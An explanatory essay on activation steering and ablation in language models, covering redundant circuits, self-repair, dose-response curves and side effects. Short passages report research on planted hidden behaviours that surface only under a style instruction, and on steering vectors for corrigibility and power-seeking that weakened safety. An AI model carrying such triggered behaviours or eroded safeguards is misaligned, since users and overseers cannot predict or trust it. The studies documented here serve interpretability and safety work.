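# Editing a model's behaviour at several sites when its circuits are redundant

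## How activation edits work and what redundancy means

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Its weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine the arithmetic in each layer. An edit is a change to activations or weights meant to make some behaviour more or less likely. For example, engineers use edits to reduce sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who may be wrong) or to increase honesty. An edit's site is the place where it acts, which can be a whole layer, one component of a layer, a single neuron, or a direction within a layer.

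Editing one site often works only partly. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in two open models by editing one middle layer of each. Each test question gave a user's philosophical opinion and two possible answers, one of which matched it. The edit lowered the rate at which Gemma 2 27B chose the matching answer by 8.9 points, from 59.7% to about 51%, and lowered Qwen 3 32B's rate by 20.9 points, from 84% to about 63%. Gemma's remaining rate may not reflect sycophancy, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still match it about half the time. Qwen's remaining rate is harder to explain this way because it is well above half.

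An edit can fall short because it was too weak or targeted slightly the wrong thing. It can also fall short because of redundancy. The model may contain several routes (chains of components that carry a signal to the output), and any one of them may be able to support much of the behaviour. An edit that blocks one route then leaves the others working.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model maintains one vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from one token position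 to another, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at a single position. For layer *l*, with *a* for the attention output and *m* for the MLP output, the step is:

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer. Each output stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can add to parts of the stream that do not overlap. Two heads could therefore carry the same signal along different directions, and an edit along one direction would miss the other.

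After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector by a measure of its length (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

### Directions, probes and circuits

A direction is a vector *v̂* of length one. The dot product h · v̂ measures how far an activation *h* extends along it. Researchers often find that a property of the text, or of the answer the model is about to give, corresponds roughly to a direction. One way to look for this direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations.

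Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied a probe to Llama 3.3 70B. Given 100 requests for things like a message with a mildly unkind premise, the model replied to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The probe used activations from just before the reply began to predict which kind of reply would follow, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. But an identically built probe on a model with 1 billion parameters, which had produced none of those replies, predicted them with an accuracy of 0.72, because the requests that drew questions were more ambiguous. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but only an edit can test whether the model uses it.

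When researchers want the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, they look for a circuit. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input, and search for the subgraph that produces the behaviour. A route is one path through the circuit.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds a direction to the activations:

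h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is the steering vector and α is the dose. A common way to compute *v* is contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in activations across many pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two related methods: activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on every attention head and edits only the heads whose probes best separate true from false answers.

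The size of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the model's activations. Kelkar and colleagues chose strengths of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen because the two models' activations differ so much in length. At a strength of 500, one of their vectors made Qwen repeat the same phrase. Jalal-Kamali's values of α are easier to interpret because the paper also gives the typical length of the stream at the edited layer, 12.1. As α rose in steps from −12 to +12, the share of 50 test requests that the model met with a clarifying question rose from 0% to 86%. At α = 0, it was 40%.

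Directional ablation removes whatever the activation holds along a direction and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

A two-dimensional example shows how directional ablation differs from steering with a negative dose. Let *v̂* be (1, 0), and let two texts produce the activations (3, 4) and (1, 4). Directional ablation turns both into (0, 4). Steering with α = −3 turns them into (0, 4) and (−2, 4), so it removes the signal from the first text but pushes the signal in the second well past zero.

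Removing a direction at one layer is often not enough, because later layers can add it back. Jalal-Kamali therefore removed the direction at all 80 layers of Llama. The number of requests where the model asked clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction barely changed the counts, so this direction does affect the behaviour. The remaining questions don't establish that the model has a second route to the behaviour, because some of the original signal may have lain outside the removed direction. That direction was estimated from 50 examples, and the estimates from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees.

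*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which covers sycophancy among other traits, describes a gentler variant. This variant replaces the activation's value along the direction with the value from a matched input that lacks the trait, rather than with zero.

### Removing a component, and measuring what it did

The same choice arises when researchers ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, because they must replace its output with something.

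- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the output that the component produced on another input.

Zero is an odd choice because a zero output does not inherently mean "no information" to the later layers. The average can be odd too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which two neurons' joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is the circle's centre, a state that no input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the general concern that both methods push activations too far from realistic values.

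Resample ablation mostly avoids this, but it is a narrower test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it and compares the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them disrupts the components that track which leader it is. It does not disrupt components that register only that the answer should be a country, so the experiment cannot detect them.

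Once a component is gone, there are two ways to say how much it mattered. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define them as follows. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component's contribution changes and every other component is held at the value it had before. The total effect is the change when everything downstream recomputes. Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect on a logit is easy to calculate. With the normalisation factor fixed, the step from stream to logits is linear, so the logit splits into one term per component:

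logit = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · cₙ + constant

Here *cᵢ* is what component *i* added to the stream, and *w* is the vector that converts the stream into the token's score. The term w · cᵢ is that component's direct effect.

The total effect of ablating a component is often smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation also disrupts whatever depended on the component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because changes elsewhere in the network make up the other 0.3. Interpretability papers call this compensation self-repair.

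Some compensation happens without another component taking over. If the ablation shortens the final vector, normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation and on 91% under resample ablation. The method of ablation can therefore alter how robust a behaviour looks.

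### Two tiny networks

In this example, two components, A and B, and a behaviour are each either on (1) or off (0). In the parallel network, the input switches on A and B separately, and the behaviour occurs if A or B is on. In the series network, the input switches on A, A switches on B, and B produces the behaviour.

| Components removed | Parallel: A or B | Series: A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
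| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who removes one component at a time from the parallel network will see no effect from either removal, and may conclude that neither component matters. In the series network, removing either component produces the full effect, so removing the other as well adds nothing.

Mueller retells a well-known parallel from the philosophy of causation, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike at once, either alone would have broken the bottle, so if we ask only what would have happened without one of them, we conclude that neither was a cause. This is called overdetermination. If one rock arrives first and the other would have hit a moment later, it is called preemption. A backup component in a model is like the later rock, in that it matters little until another component is removed.

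Suppose we want to add a behaviour when the input is absent and both components are off. In the parallel network, switching on either component is enough, so the redundancy that makes the behaviour hard to remove also makes it easy to add. Switching on one component is also enough in the series network, provided the rest of the chain works. If the behaviour instead requires A and B together, each with its own input (an AND gate), removing either one still stops the behaviour, but producing it takes both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that removal experiments therefore find the parts of an AND gate but miss those of an OR gate, while restoring components one by one in a run where the behaviour is absent does the opposite.

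In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They used removal and restoration together to sort the circuit's edges into AND, OR and additive groups, then removed one or two edges from each. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output, but that result is partly built in because the sorting already relied on removals. It is more informative that the OR edges almost always connected components with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable routes. However, the additive groups, in which each edge has its own separate effect, contributed far more to the output than the AND or OR groups did.

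This agrees with Mueller's caveat that several causes of one effect in a network usually add up. Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption. The pure OR network is best treated as an extreme case. A more realistic version gives A and B a strength of 0.8 each and caps their sum at 1. Removing either one lowers the behaviour from 1 to 0.8, while removing both lowers it to 0, a drop five times as large.

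### The comparison with drugs

Pharmacologists faced this problem first. *Combination therapeutics in complex diseases* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes three proteins, SMAD1, SMAD5 and SMAD8, that relay a growth signal in bone and can substitute for one another. Blocking one leaves the signal partly or wholly intact. Blocking the receptor upstream would stop the signal through all three, but it would also shut down other pathways that depend on that receptor. The paper therefore favours using several drugs to block the three proteins themselves. An engineer editing a model has a similar choice between making one edit before the routes divide and making a separate edit on each route.

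A doctor may add a second drug instead of giving more of the first because the first may not produce the desired effect at any dose, or because the patient may already be close to the toxic level. A second drug with different side effects can then help even if the two drugs' benefits only add together. Steering has the same limit, as Qwen's looping text shows.

| In pharmacology | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
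|---|---|---|
| Drug | Edit | A drug spreads through the body and wears off. An edit acts only where an engineer puts it, for as long as it stays on. |
| Target | Site | A protein is a distinct object. A direction is an estimate from examples and may mix several signals. |
| Dose | Strength of the edit, such as α | A milligram is the same in every patient. The same α can be mild in one model and ruinous in another. |
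| Toxicity and off-target effects | Incoherent text, lost abilities, changes in unrelated behaviour | Switching off an activation edit restores the original model. Organ damage can be permanent. |
| Resistance | Return of the behaviour after further training | Microbes and tumours evolve under treatment. A model with fixed weights does not adapt to an edit from one run to the next. |
| Combination therapy | Edits at several sites | Drugs can interfere with each other's absorption and breakdown. Edits interact through the network, where an early one changes the activations that a later one acts on. |

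The comparison is probably loosest in the resistance row. Compensation in a model happens within a single run, because later components receive different inputs and so compute different outputs. It doesn't require selection over time. The closest equivalent to evolved resistance requires retraining the model.

Editing several sites can succeed where editing one fails, but the number of sites alone does not determine whether it will or what side effects it will have. Jalal-Kamali edited 80 layers, all along one direction, and some of the behaviour survived. If A and B lie on the same chain, editing B as well as A adds side effects and no benefit. But if they lie on parallel routes, editing A can look useless until B is edited too. An engineer rarely knows in advance which case applies to a real model, and a weak result from a single edit could come from a redundant circuit or a badly aimed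 edit.

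## Measuring an edit's effect, dose and side effects

The edit lowered Qwen's rate of sycophantic answers from 84% to about 63%, but that average has several possible explanations. The dose may have been too low. The edit may have already reached its maximum effect. Or it may have worked completely on a quarter of the sycophantic answers and not at all on the rest. A higher dose would help in some of these cases and only cause damage in others, so an engineer should find out which one applies before editing a second site.

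### Scoring a behaviour

The simplest behaviour score compares two fixed answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave models questions with two options, one of which matched the behaviour, and subtracted one logit from the other:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

If the model can give only these two answers, the probability of the matching one is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The logit difference can reveal changes that are hard to see in the probability. Suppose an edit lowers *m* by 2 on every question. Where *m* falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. Where *m* falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Someone looking only at probabilities might conclude that the edit had missed the second question.

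Multiple-choice tests don't show what a model writes when it answers freely. For free text, researchers usually ask another language model to act as a judge. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, gave a judge a definition of each behaviour and four described levels, then averaged the levels, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers it re-scored in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a human rater was much weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings met the team's standard for agreement (a rank correlation of at least 0.70) on only four. Two judges can misjudge a behaviour in the same way, so a change in a judge's score is safest to trust where someone has compared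 that score with human ratings.

Some behaviours need no judge. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered the length of a model's reasoning and simply counted tokens.

Any score should be reported on held-out inputs, meaning inputs not used to build or tune the edit. If an engineer tries 30 layers and reports the best layer's score on the same questions used to choose it, part of its apparent advantage will be luck. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the final test.

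The edit also needs a control, because any large enough change disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may agree with users less often for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The standard control adds a random direction of equal size at the same site. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random directions moved the judge's scores by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, while the smallest effect their main experiment could detect was about 0.1 points. One random direction may have an unusually small effect, so it is better to try several. For an edit that erases many directions, the matching control erases a random subspace of the same dimension.

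A test can also fail to detect an edit's side effects. Bhandari and Wade planned to track general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that their models answered in a single step. Their vector acted only at the last token position, so it intervened once per exam question but hundreds of times in a long written answer. Exam scores stayed flat at every dose. When they steered every position, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved in writing.

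### Potency and ceiling

To separate a weak dose from a limited edit, an engineer has to test several doses and plot the result. Pharmacologists often describe such a dose-response curve with the Hill equation, which the physiologist Archibald Hill introduced in 1910 for the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin:

E(d) = E₀ + (Emax − E₀) × dⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + dⁿ)

Here *d* is the dose, E₀ is the level without the drug, Emax is the level at which the curve flattens, and *n* sets how steeply the curve rises. EC50 is the dose that gives half the maximum change. A drug with a low EC50 is potent, but its potency doesn't determine its maximum effect.

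Suppose three edits reduce the share of sycophantic answers, all with n = 2. The last three columns give the reduction in percentage points.

| Edit | EC50 | Plateau | Dose 4 | Dose 12 | Dose 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potent | 4 | 60 | 30 | 54 | 59 |
| Less potent | 12 | 60 | 6 | 30 | 54 |
| Capped | 4 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

The less potent edit and the capped edit look identical at dose 4 but differ at dose 12. The less potent edit has the same curve as the potent one, shifted to the right, so it needs a higher dose or a better site. The capped edit's curve has almost flattened, so increasing its dose will mostly add side effects.

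We would expect a low plateau if the behaviour has routes that the edit does not touch. In the earlier network where A and B each had a strength of 0.8, no edit to A alone could lower the behaviour below 0.8. But a plateau could also occur because the direction is slightly wrong or because the score has a floor, as Gemma's sycophancy rate may have had near 50%.

The model may also break before the edit's effect plateaus. If it stops writing coherent text above dose 8, the less potent edit in the table can't produce a change of more than about 18 points. Its ceiling (the largest change at any dose where the model still writes coherently) is then low because the edit has low potency. A curve that is still rising at the last usable dose is a sign of this. Directional ablation gives less of this information because the dose can't go beyond removing the whole direction.

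Real models tend to produce S-shaped curves. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve in a simplified model where every concept is a separate set of tokens. Their tests on 11 language models mostly matched this result, although in some cases the output became mostly punctuation and the curve was no longer S-shaped. *Why Steering Works* (2026) fitted curves to several kinds of edit on Gemma 2 9B, including edits for power-seeking, and most fits explained over 95% of the variance.

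A good fit doesn't determine the EC50, because several S-shaped formulas can pass through the same points and give different EC50s. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the midpoints of steering curves in two settings and found that the estimated shift varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula. The direction of the shift depended much less on the formula.

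Pinto's two settings were ordinary chat and an agent loop, in which a model uses tools over several turns. In the cases described here, the vector made models refuse requests more often. Gemma 3 12B reached the halfway point in the agent loop at 62% of its chat dose, while Llama 3.1 8B needed a dose about 21% higher than in chat. The fitted plateaus differed by no more than 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the setups that passed Pinto's checks. So changing the setting mostly changed the vector's potency, although the curves also changed shape somewhat. The Llama shift is uncertain under a stricter rule about which doses to include.

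The size of the effect in the agent loop relative to chat depended on the dose, so comparing them at a single dose could have been misleading. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect in the agent loop was about ten times the chat effect at one dose and 0.84 times at another. In all five setups in this part of the analysis, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

A sweep can also go too far. In one OLMo 2 7B setup, the agent-loop response rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve's midpoint was 37, beyond the collapse, which implied that the agent loop needed a much higher dose than chat. The raw data's halfway crossings implied that it needed a slightly lower dose. Pinto excluded this setup.

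Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why we learn little from very high doses. As α grows, the added vector αv becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream, and normalisation then scales the total back to an ordinary size. The output approaches a fixed distribution over tokens that depends on the vector and not on the prompt. The curve therefore flattens at high doses whether or not the model has other routes to the behaviour.

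### What a 50% average can hide

Pharmacologists distinguish graded responses from all-or-none responses. Blood pressure can fall by any amount in a patient, while a seizure either stops or continues. For an all-or-none response, the dose-response curve shows the share of patients who respond at each dose. Its midpoint, the ED50, is the dose at which half of patients respond.

The same distinction matters for a partly successful edit. For example, a model might always give sycophantic answers to a set of 100 prompts before an edit, and give them 50% of the time on average afterwards. Every prompt may now have a 50% chance of a sycophantic answer, or 50 prompts may never get one while the other 50 always do.

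With one answer per prompt, these cases look the same, since the engineer counts about 50 sycophantic answers either way. Sampling two answers per prompt separates them:

| | Both sycophantic | One of each | Neither sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt half changed | about 25 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Half the prompts fully changed | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The difference is easy to see with ten answers per prompt. If every prompt has a 50% chance of giving either kind of answer each time, only about one prompt in 500 will give ten answers of the same kind.

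If the edit produces half the intended change on every prompt, it affects something that all of them use, and the next step is to raise the dose or look for a second route that is active on all of them. If it works fully on half the prompts and fails on the rest, it makes more sense to compare the failures with the successes. The failures may depend on a different route, or they may share something simpler, such as a user who sounds more certain.

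An edit can split prompts cleanly into those whose answers change and those whose answers don't, even when only one mechanism is at work. Suppose the edit lowers the logit difference by 2 on all 100 prompts, of which 50 started at 1 and 50 at 3. A model that always picks the higher-scoring answer will change its answer on the first 50, which are now at −1, and keep it on the others, which are now at 1. A dose a little over one and a half times as large would change the remaining answers too. Recording the logit difference as well as the final answer guards against mistaking such a split for evidence of two mechanisms.

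*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-or-none measure of whether any tested dose gives the desired response to a prompt without degenerate text, and records the lowest dose that does. This is useful for finding prompts that no dose can change. But it can overstate how well a deployed edit would work, because it uses the best dose for each prompt, whereas a deployed edit often uses one dose for all of them.

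### How reliable edits are across inputs and models

An average effect can hide large differences between questions, as Tan and colleagues showed in 2024. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets at seven strengths, and fitted a line to each question's logit difference as the strength increased. A positive slope means the vector pushed the answer in the intended direction. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is +0.5, which makes a strong but inconsistent edit look weak.

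Some of this variation came from the answers' labels rather than the behaviour. The vectors often worked better when the answer that matched the behaviour had a particular label, such as A instead of B or "Yes" instead of "No", even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. Labels explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. If an edit failed on half the questions, an engineer might wrongly suspect a second route when the vector had partly picked up a preference for a letter.

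*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a steering vector may be unreliable if it needs many training examples to settle, which takes little compute to check. Across 36 datasets, vectors for the more steerable behaviours settled after fewer examples. Vectors settled fastest when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. When those differences point in dissimilar directions, their average may be a poor direction for many individual inputs, and a weak edit is then not evidence of redundancy.

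*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the reliability of three older methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. One method, the function vector, averages the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from examples, then adds the combined output to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. The tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. With default settings, 47% of the model–task pairs reached half of the model's accuracy when given five examples. Searching over the layer, the strength and the number of heads raised this to 76%, but only 28% matched the full five-example accuracy.

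These figures are optimistic because they use the best setting for each pair, but they still show that a poor first result often comes from a bad choice of settings. One case in the search looked more like a distributed mechanism. For naming capitals, the edit didn't work at all on Mistral 7B v0.3 until the vector was built from 128 heads, and the results kept improving up to 512 heads, about half of the model's total.

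In Bhandari and Wade's 2026 dose sweeps, steering four models towards longer reasoning had a graded effect. Qwen 2.5 7B's median answer grew from 203 tokens to 258 as the dose rose from 0 to 40. Steering the other way shortened answers by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and beyond that the models abruptly returned empty answers. Steering with one vector at one site can therefore have a graded effect in one direction and a low ceiling in the other. The experiment doesn't show why. Other routes may keep the answers long, or the decision to stop writing may be all-or-none. The sweeps used only about ten prompts per dose, so the percentages are rough.

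### Side effects

An edit that changes its target by the right amount may still be unusable because of its side effects. Ong and colleagues measured these for 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where they could steer 52, 52 and 47 of the behaviours respectively. For each steerable behaviour, they tried five doses on up to 96 prompts, sampled four answers per dose, and had the judge score every answer for all 67 behaviours. They measured the size of each side effect as the slope of that behaviour's score against the dose.

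Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs showed a significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, measured from the most negative dose to the most positive. The expected effect of steering in only one direction from zero is roughly half that. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points across the full dose range.

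A single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Edits that increased initiative also tended to increase explanation and examples. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. An engineer could therefore catch many side effects by checking whether answers have become more elaborate, but not all of them, because about half of the significant effects barely changed when the researchers removed this pattern from the data.

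The similarity between steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects. Even the best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. One reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results.

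Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how later layers change a vector and then applying probes for each behaviour. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, their method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This is accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test first, but not to replace testing.

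Some side effects may not show up in any measurement of the unedited model. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictitious character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Afterwards the model never discouraged friendships by default, but it did so in 45% of its answers when instructed to use the duck style. Without the documents, the same instructions had no such effect. Activation steering could also bring out a hidden linked behaviour. The researchers planted these links deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary training creates them. But they are a good reason to test for side effects with the edit switched on, even for behaviours that the original model never shows.

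A vector with a harmless purpose can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, and in many deployments this is the side effect that matters most. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether it can be separated from the intended effect. They used vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness in three open models. An optimiser searched for a single direction to subtract from each vector while keeping the vector's intended effect and not making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

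On average, safety returned to roughly the level of the unedited model or better. The corrected vectors had 87.6% of their original effect in Qwen 2.5 14B, 104.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 112.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest figure was about 75%, for positive steering of the 14B model.

The separation depended heavily on the optimiser's conditions. Llama's original corrigibility vector raised the behaviour score by 1.68 points on a ten-point scale, and the corrected one raised it by 1.75. Without the condition that protected the effect, the corrected vector lowered the score by 1.34 points. Without the condition on harmless requests, refusals of those requests rose by about 13 percentage points. Subtracting more directions could also weaken the effect. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one cut the effect from 1.11 points to 0.49. Most of the harm to safety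 can therefore be removed from these vectors, but removing it can also remove the intended effect, so an engineer has to measure both during the process.

### The therapeutic index and the usable range

Pharmacologists summarise the gap between benefit and harm with the therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

The TD50 is the dose toxic to half of patients, and the ED50 is the dose that works in half. A drug with a TD50 of 40 mg and an ED50 of 10 mg has a therapeutic index of 40/10, or 4.

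The index can make a drug look safer than it is, because it uses only the midpoints of two curves. If both follow the Hill equation with n = 8, about 18 mg works in 99% of patients and toxicity doesn't reach 1% until about 22 mg, so a dose between the two suits almost everyone. With n = 2, the index is still 4, but no dose is both reliable and safe, because it takes about 99 mg to help 99% of patients and 4 mg is already toxic to 1%.

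An edit's usable range is the set of doses strong enough to change the behaviour but weak enough to leave the model coherent and capable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a flip point, where the behaviour changes, followed by a sweet spot and then a collapse point as the dose increases. Side effects other than collapse can also limit the dose. In Qwen 2.5 models, stronger emotion vectors brought Chinese words into the output, which a coherence check might pass and an English-only safety filter might miss.

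The lower limit on the dose depends on how much change the engineer needs, and the upper limit on how much damage is acceptable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing a dose in two steps. The engineer first finds the highest dose that doesn't cause clear degeneration, such as output that no longer depends on the prompt. From the doses up to that point, the engineer picks the one that has the largest effect without reducing general quality by more than a set amount.

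Their theory also predicts that, at small doses, the model's average prediction error on general text rises with the square of the dose, so halving a small dose cuts the damage to about a quarter. Whether a small dose is worthwhile depends on how the target behaviour changes with dose. If it follows an S-curve, the curve can start out nearly flat, in which case a small dose does little damage but also barely changes the behaviour.

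Comparing the side effects of two edits is fairer when their intended effects are equal than when their doses are equal. To do this, Bhandari and Wade found the dose that produced a set fraction of the maximum effect, usually half, and measured mathematics accuracy at that dose. For sentiment vectors in three uncompressed models, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The same method at first failed for answer length because it recorded a length of zero when every answer at a dose failed. In three of the four models, it then treated that zero as the maximum effect. The average side effect was 8 points where few answers near the chosen dose had failed, and 53 points where at least 30% had. The researchers fixed the method by excluding any dose at which more than 10% of answers failed.

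Their sweeps also show how much the range varies between models. The doses below kept failures near zero when the researchers steered reasoning length. All the vectors had length one, so dividing a dose by the residual stream's typical length gives the dose's relative size.

| Model | Typical stream length | Clean doses | Clean doses relative to stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 267 | −40 to +40 | −0.15 to +0.15 |
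| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | −200 to +200 | −0.50 to +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | −0.64 to +0.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | −0.38 to +0.38 |

The highest clean doses differ by a factor of 50 in raw units and about six after the adjustment. Pinto similarly found that dividing midpoints by the stream's length reduced their spread between setups from a factor of 479 to about 22. An engineer therefore can't copy even a relative dose from one model to another.

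The range also varies between behaviours within one model. Ong and colleagues set its limits by allowing the steered text's perplexity (how poorly the unedited model predicts it) to rise at most 20% above its usual level, and by requiring that the text not become too repetitive. In Gemma 3 4B, the widest range was more than seven times the narrowest. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports the practical result in Llama 3.3 70B, where using the same strength for every feature turned some outputs into gibberish and left others barely steered.

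If an edit's effect is still rising at the highest usable dose, side effects are limiting the dose before the effect levels off. A more potent direction or a better site might be enough to fix this. If the effect levels off well below that dose, on prompts that the score can measure properly, the case for a second edit elsewhere in the network is stronger, provided that the two edits together don't do as much damage as a higher dose of the first would.

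## Why removing one component leaves much of the behaviour

An edit's effect can level off early because later components respond to it and offset part of the change. Researchers agree that this compensation happens but disagree about its cause. Backup components may take over the edited component's function, or some components may already have been counteracting its output and now have less to counteract. Both explanations can fit the result of a first edit but predict opposite results for a second.

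### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation with 15 replacements per prompt, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation.

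Later layers responded to the loss of an attention layer in two ways. In the worked examples, one later attention layer added much more to the logit of the model's top answer, and several MLP layers that had been lowering this logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

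Two toy models show why erasure and self-repair are easy to confuse. In both, a component writes *x*, a later component writes *f*, and the output is x + f. In the erasure model, *f* is always −x, so the output is zero whatever *x* is. In the self-repair model, *f* is zero until someone removes *x*, and then *f* equals the removed value. Removing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both models, but only the self-repair model has a backup.

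Models can learn to compensate for a missing component without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and was an early explanation for the effect. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, and it still compensated. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

### What the repair consists of

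Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the gap between two changes:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Ablating the head described earlier, which directly added 0.5 to the correct token's logit, lowered that logit by 0.2. The self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This formula measures how much the rest of the model compensated, but it doesn't show which parts did so or why.

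Some of the 0.3 may come from normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component changes its output, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit was 15 and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The existing logit grows by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, while the lost direct effect becomes 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor can produce almost the whole repair without any backup. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation restored, on average, roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap the ratio's extreme values on some tokens.

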